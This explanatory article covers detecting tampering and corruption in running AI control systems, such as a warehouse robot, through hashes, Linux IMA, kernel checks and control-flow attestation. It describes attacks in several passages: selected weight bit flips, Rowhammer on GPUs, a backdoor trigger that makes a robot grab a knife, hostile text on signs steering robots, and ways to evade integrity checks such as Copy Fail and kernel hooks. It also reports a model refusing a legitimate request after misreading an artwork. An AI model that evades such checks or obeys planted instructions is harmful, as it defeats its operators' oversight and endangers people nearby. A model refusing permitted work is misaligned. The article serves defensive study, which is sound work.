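# Checking a running AI control system for tampering and corruption

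## What does it mean to check a running AI system for changes?

An AI control system is software in which a learned model chooses the actions of a machine, an industrial process or a software agent. Examples include the program that steers a delivery robot and an agent that reads a company's email and pays its invoices. Everything that determines how such a system behaves is held in a computer's storage and memory as binary digits. An intruder or a failing memory chip can alter those digits. The system often keeps running afterwards and may look the same from outside.

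Checking a running system means looking for alterations of this kind while the system is operating, rather than testing it before release or taking it apart after an accident. Engineers call the property being checked integrity, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines as the "absence of improper system alterations". The word "improper" matters because a control system has to change in order to keep track of where it is and what it is doing. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are allowed before anyone can check for improper ones.

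### The parts of a warehouse robot

One example is a warehouse robot with wheels and one arm that fetches boxes from shelves and carries them to a packing table. Its computer holds program code that reads the camera, runs a neural network and sends the network's output to the motors. The network is a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. The computer also holds the network's weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its outputs. Such a model can have seven billion weights, which take up about seven gigabytes at one byte each. The computer also stores settings, such as the robot's top speed and the aisles closed to it. Its working memory contains the latest camera image, the robot's estimated position and its current instruction.

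Code and weights should stay identical between updates, so comparing them with a stored record works well. Any changed digit, even one with no effect, means something has gone wrong. Settings change occasionally, such as when a supervisor closes an aisle or lowers the speed limit. A stored record still works for them if someone updates it at every authorised change. Working memory changes every second, and nobody can write down in advance what it should contain. A check can only test whether its contents are plausible (the robot's position cannot jump thirty metres in a second) or monitor what the robot does as a result. These distinctions are less clear for robots that keep learning at work, because their weights are supposed to change too.

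The European Union has put part of this sorting into law. Its Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Manufacturers will have to identify the software and data that a machine's compliance with the safety requirements depends on, and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of both legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software or configuration. If a change to settings or rules could create a hazard, the manufacturer must prevent it, even if the change comes from the machine's own learning.

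### Tampering and corruption

The regulation groups accidental and intentional corruption together, but they are very different to look for. In tampering, an attacker chooses the alteration for its effect and may know how the check works. Random corruption comes from faults such as a worn memory cell or a stray particle of radiation, and its location is arbitrary. In both cases, the smallest alteration is a bit flip, which changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

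The damage from flipping bits in a model's weights depends greatly on which bits are flipped, as an experiment in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows. A real robot arm tried to place a block in a bowl twenty times under each condition. It succeeded 14 times with unaltered weights, 16 times after 100 random bit flips (a difference well within chance), and never after 100 flips that the researchers had selected for their effect. In simulation, a model that had succeeded 88% of the time failed all 50 trials after three selected flips. After 300 random flips, its success rate was 80% in one run and averaged 90% over five runs.

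The team wrote the altered values directly into the robot's weights, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could cause those 100 flips through the hardware. Random flips can also be harmful. These models stored each weight in eight bits, which limits how much one flip can change it. When the team stored the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers instead, ten or more random flips were enough to produce invalid values.

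Still, the damage does not grow in proportion to the number of altered digits, which affects how a check should be designed. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor examines a random one in every thousand weights on each pass. A single pass would almost certainly detect damage scattered over ten thousand weights, but it would miss three selected flips 997 times out of 1,000.

Unlike a worn memory cell, an attacker can also work around a check. Gao and colleagues put only the last stage of one model out of the attacker's reach. This stage turns internal values into movements and is the intuitive place to guard. They then searched the remaining weights again and found three flips that did nearly as much damage.

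It may not be possible to tell from an alteration whether it was deliberate or accidental. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that open a security hole. The flipped bits look like any others. A check can usually establish that something changed, and someone then has to find out why. The cause matters because loading a clean copy of the weights repairs a random fault but does nothing about an intruder who still has access.

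### Same system, same behaviour

There are two ways to notice an alteration. A reference check tests whether the system is still the same by comparing part of it with a reference, a trusted record of what that part should be. A behavioural check tests whether the system still acts as it did by comparing what it does with a behavioural profile, a model of normal operation. Engineers learn this profile from recorded runs or derive it from the design.

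The simplest reference is a full copy. For the robot's weights, that means storing another seven gigabytes and comparing them byte by byte. A hash is much smaller. It is a short value of fixed length, often 32 bytes, that a program computes from the whole file. For a cryptographic hash, it must be computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output, according to the *Hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Simpler checksums do not meet this requirement. They detect accidental damage well enough, but an attacker can easily adjust an altered file until its checksum matches the original.

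Even a good hash can be defeated if it is stored on the robot next to the weights, because anyone who can rewrite the weights can also compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. A keyed check prevents this by mixing a secret key into the computation, so that someone without the key cannot produce a valid value for altered weights. This kind of check is usually called a message authentication code. According to the definitions in NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry, it detects both accidental and intentional modifications, though this holds only as long as the attacker cannot get the key.

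Ordinary devices already run such checks. *Runtime System Integrity Checking*, from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks and defences, describes one in which the operating system compares files with stored hashes as it reads them from storage. If they don't match, it logs the event, refuses the read or halts the machine. On the warehouse robot, this would catch an altered weights file when it is loaded, but not a bit that flips in memory an hour later. Catching that requires rereading the memory repeatedly. MITRE's *Firmware Embedded Monitoring Code* describes a small component inside the device's built-in software that scans the pages of memory that should stay constant and can lock a page if it finds a change.

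When the hashes match, the operator knows that the robot's weights are identical to those used to compute the reference hash. The match is not evidence that those weights were good. The network could have been badly trained, or an attacker could have altered it before anyone recorded the reference hash.

Some alterations show up only in a reference check. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in robot models, includes a demonstration with a robot told to pick up a carrot and put it in a pot. It normally does so, but when an eggplant is in view, the robot given the same instruction grasps a knife and moves it towards the middle of the workspace. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error and active from then on. A behavioural check would find nothing odd until the eggplant appeared, and by then the robot would already be reaching for the knife. If an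 attacker had swapped weights with a trigger like this into the warehouse robot overnight, a hash comparison in the morning would expose them before the robot moved.

Attackers often plant triggers of this kind during training or in the supply chain, so the owner's reference may already include them. Adding one later by flipping a few bits seems harder. Gao and colleagues tried to make a model misbehave only when it saw a checkerboard pattern, but with 10 to 30 flips its ordinary performance collapsed too. Attackers seem more likely to replace the whole weights file, which is also the change a hash catches most easily.

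A robot can also be misdirected when nobody has altered it. Suppose someone tapes a sheet to a shelf with a printed instruction to take every box to the loading dock. The camera picks up the text, the model treats it as an instruction, and the robot takes the boxes to the wrong place even though every hash matches. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes this kind of attack, in which hostile text appears on a notice, label or wall sign while the robot's actual task instruction stays the same. The study's success rates are upper bounds because the model received the text directly, without the errors of reading it through a camera. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) also lists speech, web pages, the robot's stored memories and messages from other agents as routes for hostile instructions.

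A behavioural check at least has a chance here, because boxes arriving at the loading dock do not fit the profile, but it could still fail. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports two tests on a small robot arm controlled by GPT-4o, now an old model. In one, a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", and the model raised a false safety alert and refused a legitimate request. In the other, a handwritten note correctly warned that the paint on a toy was still wet, but the model moved the toy anyway. Stopping because of a sign was wrong in the first test but would have been right in the second, and a profile built from movements alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

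### Measuring a check

Coverage is the share of the system's parts, or of possible changes, that a check can detect. If the robot's monitor hashes the code and weights but skips the settings, it covers more than 99.99% of the bytes that should stay fixed, but someone can still raise the speed limit unnoticed. The percentage of bytes covered is therefore a poor guide by itself. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, one model still succeeded in 60% of trials after 100 selected flips when a well-chosen 3.1% of its weights were protected from the attacker. When a random 3% were protected instead, success fell to 10% after three flips. The benefit of choosing the weights this way did not extend to a model of another design. Behavioural checks can also miss changes. The same team found three flips that reversed the gripper's open-or-close command on 99% of steps but barely affected the arm's motion,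 so a monitor that tracked only the arm would have detected almost nothing.

The detection rate is the share of real changes that raise an alarm. If engineers alter the robot 200 times in a test and the monitor raises an alarm for 180, the rate is 90%. The rate depends heavily on which alterations they try, and a rate measured on random bit flips is a poor guide to the rate for deliberately chosen ones. A cryptographic hash detects practically 100% of changes to the data it covers, so the main question with reference checks is what they cover.

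The false alarm rate is the share of checks on an unaltered system that raise an alarm. The hash of an unchanged file stays the same, so false alarms are mainly a problem for behavioural checks, where a heavy box or a wet floor can make an unaltered robot move strangely. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms when checks are frequent. A monitor that judges the robot's motion once a second through a ten-hour shift makes 36,000 checks, and at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand it would stop the robot unnecessarily about 36 times per shift.

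Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm. If a monitor repeatedly checks all the weights and each pass takes ten minutes, a bit flip in a weight it has just checked will go undetected for almost ten minutes. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers about 900 metres in that time. The monitor will miss a change that an attacker makes and undoes between two passes. With a behavioural check, the delay depends on how long the robot takes to do something unusual.

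Overhead is the extra time, memory, energy or chip area that a check uses. For a model with seven billion one-byte weights, Gao and colleagues estimate that storing one check byte for every eight bytes of weights would take roughly 0.9 gigabytes, not including the work of verifying them. The robot's computer already reads those weights to choose each movement, so a monitor that rereads them competes for the same memory. To halve the ten-minute delay, the monitor would have to read everything twice as often.

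## How does software change while it runs, and how often?

Accidental changes to a running computer's memory come mainly from radiation, ageing hardware and manufacturing defects. Radiation has the simplest mechanism. Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of smaller particles, one of which can flip a bit in a memory cell it hits, an event called a single event upset. The cell is undamaged and stores the next value correctly, so the evidence disappears once a program overwrites the cell or the power goes off.

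Some of these particles reach the ground, and muons are the most abundant charged particles near sea level. According to *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* (2026), beam experiments have confirmed that muons can upset electronics, and the effect grows as chip features shrink. Even so, radiation rarely corrupts data silently on the ground, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). Ageing and manufacturing defects are a growing concern in large data centres, where heat, heavy workloads and the number of devices make them more likely.

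A worn or defective circuit can repeatedly produce wrong values, sometimes only when the chip is hot or busy, and may also corrupt a freshly loaded copy of the weights. If the hardware does not report the error, the result is silent data corruption.

### The Airbus recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the crew while cruising in clear, smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the investigation record on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot corrected the dive after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, adds that the dive probably happened during a switchover of the elevator aileron computer, which moves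 the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. That computer runs conventional software with no learned model, but a flipped bit can corrupt either kind of software.

Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the Airbus fleet in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC. Many of them had to go back to an older version of the software. The US regulator, the FAA, estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, at three hours of work each.

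The software version can matter even when the particle strikes hardware, because software can help protect against the resulting errors. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that aircraft designers expect upsets and plan for them. Several channels make the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong, and the software may also keep spare copies of critical values. Daniels guesses that the newer version added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too few safeguards of its own.

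The Sun's role in the incident is doubtful. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found Airbus's word "intense" puzzling, because radiation on the aircraft's route that day was normal for its altitude. SIDC considers a cosmic ray more plausible than a solar particle. Airbus ran possible causes through a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except an upset caused by radiation, which is weaker evidence than a recorded flip would be. In July 2026 the European regulator, EASA, kept its ban on the newer version, but its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The American investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Daniels.

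If a particle did cause the dive, it did so at a normal radiation level, so the same could happen on any flight at that altitude. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude briefly rose to almost ten times the normal level, and experts cited by SIDC estimated that errors in aircraft memory peaked at around 60 per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a seven-gigabyte model on board would have had about 420 bit flips an hour without error correction.

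Better records would help with cases like this. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of all critical data and restored any copy that an upset had corrupted. It also stored a count of the corruptions in memory that survives a loss of power. He suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude and that most designs simply tolerate them.

### Corruption in large fleets

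Data centres offer better statistics because they run thousands of similar machines and their operators investigate failures. Meta found silent data corruption on about one in 1,000 of its machines, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on data storage.

Other figures come from companies training large language models, where one wrong value can spread to every machine taking part. Altenbernd and colleagues cite two earlier reports. Silent corruption disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks, and Meta reported six incidents during a 54-day run training Llama 3, now an old model, on 16,384 graphics processors. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in all, so silent corruption caused a small share of the failures that people noticed.

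The six incidents in that run amount to about one per 400 years of operation by a single processor. A company running a thousand robots around the clock, each with one such processor, would therefore expect an incident about every five months.

This is only a rough guide. Meta could count only the corruption it noticed, so the true rate was probably higher, and a robot's computer works under different conditions from a data centre's. Faults are also spread unevenly across machines. If one machine in 1,000 has a defective chip, most of the company's robots may never have a problem while one has it repeatedly, and the fleet average would greatly understate the risk for that robot.

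Stored files can change too. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also describes a six-month study at the physics laboratory CERN in 2007, in which about 97 petabytes of writes across 3,000 computers left 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. The study found 500 errors, or one for every 194 terabytes written. At that rate, a seven-gigabyte weights file would be corrupted about once in 28,000 copies. Each error damaged about a quarter of a megabyte on average, so a corrupted file would lose a stretch of data rather than a bit or two. The figures come from old equipment, but they are a reason to check a weights file after copying it.

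### Which bit flips

The position of a flipped bit matters because each bit in a stored number has a different value. Suppose the warehouse robot stores a weight as a signed eight-bit integer, which can hold any whole number from −128 to 127. From right to left, the first seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the last is worth −128. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes a weight of 5.

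| Bit that flips | Stored digits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 00000101 | 5 |
| The bit worth 1 | 00000100 | 4 |
| The bit worth 64 | 01000101 | 69 |
| The bit worth −128 | 10000101 | −123 |

Bit flips have a far wider range of effects on floating-point numbers. This format resembles scientific notation, with some bits holding the digits (the fraction) and others holding an exponent that sets the number's size. For a weight of 0.05 in a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the value by about 0.00003, while flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies it by 65,536, to about 3,277. Other exponent flips produce infinity or "not a number", a code for an invalid result that tends to spread through every later calculation. This helps explain why the robot models in the previous section tolerated random flips much better with eight-bit weights than with 16-bit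 floating-point ones.

Researchers had shown by 2019 that an attacker who chooses the right bits can ruin an image classifier by flipping only a few of them. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of a real graphics card, and a single flip cut the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by between 56% and 80%. The damaging flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight.

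Altenbernd and colleagues tested how flips in each bit position affect language model training. They trained a small model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps, repeatedly flipping one chosen bit in the numbers going into its matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent bits, not the sign or fraction, had a measurable effect. Of the exponent bits that mattered, flipping the lower ones made the trained model worse, and flipping the higher ones produced invalid values. The team injected faults far more often than real hardware produces them, so the experiment doesn't measure how often training fails in practice.

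Random bit flips can also harm a model that has finished training. Altenbernd and colleagues cite work by Sun and others in which such flips degraded the output of several language models more than earlier research had suggested, and larger models were no more resilient than small ones. These results are more worrying than those for eight-bit robot models, and the number format may partly explain the difference.

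Corruption seldom produces invalid values, which software can test for with little computation. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor while it ran 63 small test programs. Only 1.01% of the corrupted results were invalid values (infinity or "not a number"). A monitor that checked only for these values would have missed about 99% of the corruption at the point where it arose, though a neural network might later turn some of the other wrong values into invalid ones.

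In the same simulations, fewer than 40% of the errors flipped a single bit, and the rest changed several bits of a value together. Engineers commonly measure a monitor's detection rate by flipping one random bit at a time, which tests it on only a minority of the errors that a faulty processor produces.

### Rowhammer

An attacker can reach a running system's memory through a software flaw such as Copy Fail, covered in the next section, or through the physics of the memory chip. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in cells packed closely into rows. When a program rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row, neighbouring rows can lose charge and some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer.

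This is dangerous because the attacker's program never writes to the victim's data, so the usual rules about which data each program may change do not stop it. The attacker must run a program on the same hardware, as cloud customers who take turns on one graphics card can. A robot that runs only its manufacturer's software is less exposed, unless an intruder gains an ordinary user account on it.

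Researchers have known about Rowhammer in computers' main memory for more than a decade, but graphics cards, which run most neural networks, seemed harder to attack. GPUHammer was the first successful attack on a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips in the four memory regions it targeted on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, or about 16 per gigabyte. The card's error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair small errors and report some larger ones, was switched off. NVIDIA recommended switching it on as the main defence, and this worked against so few flips.

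A year later, in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same model of card, again without error correction. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. They produced about 378,000 per gigabyte on an RTX A5000, and between 70,000 and 80,000 on both the A4500 and the A4000. These rates approach the 550,000 per gigabyte that other researchers had reached in ordinary computer memory.

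### What error-correcting memory misses

Error-correcting memory on these cards works in small blocks. As far as researchers can tell, the card stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in a block flips, the card repairs it. If two flip, it can report an error but cannot identify which bits to restore. If three flip, it may misread the pattern as a single flip, change the wrong bit and pass on corrupted data without warning.

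The protection therefore depends on flips being rare enough that they seldom share a block. If eight flips were scattered at random over the half gigabyte that GPUHammer attacked, the chance of any two sharing a block would be less than one in a million. But the expected number of shared blocks grows with the square of the number of flips. On the A5000, GPUThor flipped about 94,000 bits in a quarter of a gigabyte, which contains some 17 million blocks. Random placement would put two flips in about 265 of them. GPUThor found 306, so chance alone accounts for most of the double flips on that card. Across all four cards, it found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

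Lin and colleagues then repeated the attack on the A6000 with error correction switched on and caused an average of one unrepairable error an hour. They estimate one every 20 minutes for the A5000, which they could not test this way because the cloud provider they rented it from did not let them change the setting. Each error stops the card until someone resets it or restarts the computer, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud service. An attacker could use these errors alone to shut down a robot's controller in the middle of a task.

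The team showed that the attack could also give someone with an ordinary user account full control of the computer, despite error correction. Some triple flips went undetected, and even when a double flip was reported, programs could use the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds before the card stopped. The team told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep the results confidential until late August.

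Error correction is still worth switching on, because it repairs almost all of the individual flips and turns most of the remaining errors into visible failures. The card also counts the errors it repairs, and ordinary programs can read the count. In the A5000 test, there were about 300 flips for every block hit twice, so a sudden jump in repairs would probably give some warning of an attack like this. An attacker who already knew which cells were weak might cause a smaller jump.

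Error-correcting memory also has a more basic limit, even when nobody is attacking. It protects data only while they are stored in that memory. Daniels points out that it does not cover upsets inside the processor, such as in its registers and cache, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. Altenbernd and colleagues note that it also misses errors that arise during a calculation or on an unprotected connection between components. If a defective circuit multiplies two correct numbers and gets the wrong answer, the memory will store that answer with check bits that match it.

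The flip rates from GPUThor do not apply to every machine. All four cards belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. Data-centre processors such as the H100 use stacked memory (HBM), and many small robot computers use low-power memory (LPDDR). Older laboratory tests that Lin and colleagues cite in GPUHammer produced Rowhammer flips in early versions of both, so neither is immune. But nobody can predict from A6000 results how easily bits would flip in an H100 or a robot's computer.

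An attacker next to the machine may not need to run any software on it. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used physical interference to corrupt the model controlling a robot arm while it was running, leaving the copy on disk unchanged.

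## How is running code compared with a stored reference?

The oldest way to check software is to compare its files with stored hashes. This detects changes on disk, but the processor runs a copy in memory, which can differ from the file. Newer tools therefore check a file as the operating system loads it, compare parts of memory with a reference afterwards, or track the order in which the program's instructions run.

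### Recording a baseline

An administrator first chooses which files to check. On the warehouse robot, these would include the control program, the libraries it uses and the operating system's own programs, but not the logs, which grow all day. A tool then computes a hash of each file and stores the hashes in a database called a baseline. The administrator should create the baseline before anyone connects the robot to a network, and keep it where an intruder cannot rewrite it. The tool recomputes the hashes at intervals and reports every file that has changed, appeared or disappeared.

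Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford wrote an early tool of this kind, Tripwire, in 1992. In break-ins the year before, intruders had altered shared libraries, files of code that many programs use, without changing the files' checksums. Tripwire could store up to ten values for each file, each from a different function, so an intruder who defeated one function would still have to defeat the others. This precaution was sensible, because researchers later learned to make two different files with the same MD5 value, and MD5 was one of the functions Tripwire used. An administrator could also compare a quick checksum every hour and a slower hash once a day.

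The open-source version of Tripwire has had no update since 2018. AIDE, which began as a free replacement for Tripwire and works in much the same way, had a new release in October 2026. Administrators can store its baseline on an external device. On Debian, a common version of Linux, AIDE runs once a day by default.

Authorised updates complicate the comparison. If an update replaces 2,000 of the robot's files, the tool will report 2,000 changes and someone has to accept them. Few people will inspect each one, so an intruder's file could end up in the new baseline. It is safer to compare the updated files with a signed list of hashes from the manufacturer.

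### From disk to memory

A baseline check cannot detect later changes to the control program. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a file when a program first opens or runs it. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA can compare the result with a hash or digital signature stored alongside the file, and refuse access if they don't match. It can also add the hash to a log that a security chip protects, so that another computer can review what the robot has loaded.

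Signatures are the better choice for code that should not change on the robot. The manufacturer signs each file with a private key that it keeps elsewhere, so an intruder who can rewrite files still cannot produce a valid signature. But the intruder could reinstall an old version of the control program that has a valid signature and a known security flaw. Because the check does not cover file names, the intruder could also give a signed test program the control program's name. Someone reviewing the log could notice either substitution.

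Coverage depends on the rules the administrator sets. The standard policy in the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* covers programs, shared libraries, add-ons to the kernel (the core of the operating system), firmware, and any file that the administrator's account reads. If the robot's control program runs under an ordinary account, which is good practice because it limits the damage from a break-in, the standard policy covers the program but not the weights and settings it reads. The policy could also miss control software written in Python, because Linux may run only the Python interpreter as a program, while the interpreter reads the robot's script as data. The administrator can add rules for these files.

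Even a check at loading time leaves a gap between checking a file and using it, often called a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A second program might rewrite the settings after IMA has hashed them but before the control program has finished reading them. To catch this, IMA logs a violation if one program has a file open for writing while another has it open for reading. The log entry shows that the recorded hash may be wrong, but not whether anyone changed the file.

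IMA also saves time by reusing earlier results. *ima* (2026), a change proposed on the Linux kernel mailing list, includes a test that runs an unchanged program three times and passes only if IMA makes a single log entry. IMA has relied on a version counter kept by the file system to decide whether a file has changed, according to a code comment on the same mailing list. A change to the Linux kernel (2026) in August makes IMA discard its earlier result as soon as a program issues a request to shorten a file.

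Some systems hash each small block of a file whenever the kernel reads it from storage, including any later rereads. Neither method rechecks data already in memory. Both run inside the kernel, so, as MITRE warns, an intruder who gains access to the kernel may be able to bypass them.

### Checking the kernel's tables

An intruder with that access can also deceive tools like AIDE. When a program asks to read a file, the kernel looks in a table for the address of the function that handles read requests. If the intruder replaces that address with the address of their own function, a change called a hook, every read request goes through the intruder's code first. That code could return the original contents of an altered file, so AIDE would compute the expected hash and miss the alteration.

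A kernel check looks for changes by hashing the kernel's code and its tables of addresses soon after a clean start, and again at intervals. Linux usually loads its kernel at a different, random address each time it starts, so the hash of a table of addresses will usually change after a restart. The checker has to record each address relative to the start of the kernel, or take a new reference after every restart.

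A checker can also compare the list of loaded kernel modules, such as the driver for the robot's camera, with an approved list. The list of loaded modules changes legitimately when someone plugs in a new device. A malicious module can delete its own entry while its code stays in memory, so a good checker also searches for executable memory that doesn't belong to any listed module.

Hooks outside the measured tables are harder to find. The kernel stores many other function addresses in the records it creates for open files, network connections and devices. An intruder can change one of these addresses without altering the main tables. The kernel creates and deletes these records as the robot works, so no fixed hash can cover them all. A checker could still test whether each address points into approved code, but it would first have to find every record.

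### Copy Fail

A flaw in Linux let intruders change a program in memory without changing its file on disk. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading the disk repeatedly, and it runs programs from these cached copies. The flaw, known as Copy Fail or CVE-2026-31431, became public on 29 April 2026, according to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Anyone with an ordinary user account could alter the cached copy of any file the account could read, and use this to take full control of the machine. An intruder with such an account on an unpatched warehouse robot could have altered its control program this way.

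File-integrity tools will probably detect Copy Fail while the altered copy is still in memory, according to the site Copy Fail, run by its discoverers at the security company Xint. AIDE and similar tools ask the kernel for a file's contents, and the kernel supplies them from the same cache that it uses to run programs. The tool therefore hashes the altered bytes, and the result does not match the baseline. Many accounts nevertheless describe Copy Fail as invisible to these tools. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the change bypasses them because the file on disk stays the same.

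The discoverers' explanation is convincing for tools that compute a fresh hash. Other tools check only a file's size, modification time and similar details, none of which Copy Fail changes. Datadog Security Labs makes the same distinction and says that these other tools cannot detect the attack.

The evidence of tampering lasts only until the machine restarts or the kernel discards the cached copy to free memory. The kernel has no record that the copy changed, so it never writes the change to disk, and it later reads the clean version back. A hash check after that will pass, even if the intruder has already used the altered program to take over the machine. Examining the robot's drive on another computer will also show nothing wrong with the file, however soon someone does it, because the change was never on the drive.

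Suppose the altered copy stays in memory for 20 minutes. A check that reads the file once an hour, at a time unrelated to the attack, has a one in three chance of catching it. A daily check has about a 1.4% chance.

According to the discoverers, IMA would stop the altered program from running if the administrator had set it to block mismatches and to measure files on every read. Without the second setting, IMA normally reuses its earlier result for a file that does not appear to have changed. If it had already hashed the robot's control program that morning, it would probably let the altered copy run.

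### Unaltered code on a forbidden path

Code can be correct in memory and still do the wrong thing. A program consists of short blocks of instructions, and at the end of each block the processor jumps to another. Some of the addresses it jumps to are stored in working memory. For example, when a function starts, the program stores the address to return to when the function finishes.

Suppose the warehouse robot reads a label with more text than the programmer allowed for. The extra text may overwrite the stored return address. When the function ends, the processor then jumps to an address that the attacker chose, perhaps to the instructions that open the gripper, skipping the test for whether the box is on the table. Attackers can also chain many fragments of existing code together in this way, a technique called return-oriented programming. Because these attacks reuse the existing code without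 changing it, every hash of the code still matches.

To detect this, engineers first work out which jumps the program may make. They record these in a control-flow graph, which has a point for each block and an arrow for each permitted jump. The graph is a reference for the program's path, as a hash is for its code. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), a review of the field, describes two ways to use it. Control-flow integrity checks jumps on the device itself and usually stops the program at a forbidden one. Control-flow attestation records the path and sends signed evidence of it to another computer, which checks whether the path was acceptable. Attestation does not itself prevent a forbidden jump, as *HPCCFA* (2026) notes about its own design.

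Local checks are faster but usually allow jumps they should block. Working out an exact graph for a complex program is an unsolved problem, so engineers permit some jumps that the program would never properly make. Many checks also ignore how the program reached the current block. If the loading routine and the emergency-stop routine both call the same function, such a check may let the function return to either one, regardless of which called it.

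### Recording the path

The first attestation system of this kind was C-FLAT. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, tested it on a syringe pump, a device that dispenses measured doses of liquid, with a Raspberry Pi computer running the pump's software. They modified the program so that every jump first called a small measuring routine in a protected part of the processor. The routine kept one running value and updated it at each jump:

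new value = hash(previous value, number of the block just left)

Because each value depends on the one before, the final value identifies the whole sequence of blocks. The other computer compares it with values computed in advance for the permitted paths. A loop would produce a different final value for each number of repetitions, so C-FLAT hashes the path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took it.

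The team then attacked the pump in two ways. One attack chained fragments of existing code to dispense liquid that nobody had requested, and it produced an unknown final value. The other changed only the stored dose. The program still followed a permitted path, but the reported number of loop repetitions showed how much liquid the pump had dispensed. The other computer can detect this second attack only if it knows the correct dose.

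Recording the path added 1.2 seconds to dispensing half a millilitre. At a typical medical rate of half a millilitre an hour, that is an overhead of about 0.03%. Most of that hour is spent waiting, so this figure is a poor guide to the overhead in busier programs. In a soldering iron's controller, C-FLAT added 237 microseconds to each pass of the temperature-control loop. That hardly matters for a loop that runs once a second. If the warehouse robot's motor controller had a similar loop running 1,000 times a second, the same delay would take up almost a quarter of the available time.

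*ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) presents a successor to C-FLAT for the small processors in embedded devices. C-FLAT's reports can become very long when a program has many possible paths through its loops. ENOLA instead reports how many times each block ran and two running keyed checks, one for returns from functions and one for other jumps. The processor's built-in security hardware computes the keyed checks, and the compiler keeps the rest of the program from using the registers that hold them. For moving the syringe, ENOLA's report took at most 88 bytes, compared with up to 1,179 for C-FLAT.

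The overhead varied widely with the program and the task. It averaged 1.3% when the pump moved the syringe but reached 67.9% when a user set the dose, because the program then runs a short, fast loop to turn the typed digits into a number. On a set of standard test programs, the average was between about 280% and 430%, depending on how the team compiled them, so the programs took roughly four to five times as long to run. The largest program the team tested had 5,480 blocks. A robot's complete Linux software is far larger, so it is more realistic to attest a small critical part, such as the code that switches the motors on.

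Reporting only violations uses fewer resources. In *RunPBA* (2025), the processor attaches a keyed check to each return address and verifies it before the function returns. It also requires certain other jumps to land at marked points in the code. If either test fails, the processor halts the program, and protected software records the fault for the device's next signed report. These processor features slowed one set of test programs by 1.1% on average and another by 4.7%, with a worst case of about 28% for a program that constantly calls functions. The figures do not cover the whole prototype, which the team could run only in a simulator. RunPBA keeps no record of the program's path, so it would have missed the changed dose in the syringe pump.

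On larger computers, an attacker who takes over a program can rewrite the record of its path if that record sits in the program's own memory. Sending every jump to a separate program avoids this but is very slow. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping the record in a walled-off section of the program's memory instead. In tests with eight programs, this was 30 to 55 times faster than using a separate program. A Python interpreter finished its task in 1.1 seconds instead of 55.5.

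The team did not compare these times with those of unmonitored programs, so the overhead of the monitoring itself is unclear. Because the processor feature that the design needs is not on sale yet, the team timed the programs on an existing chip, using a substitute instruction to imitate the time the new one would take.

### Code and data without a reference

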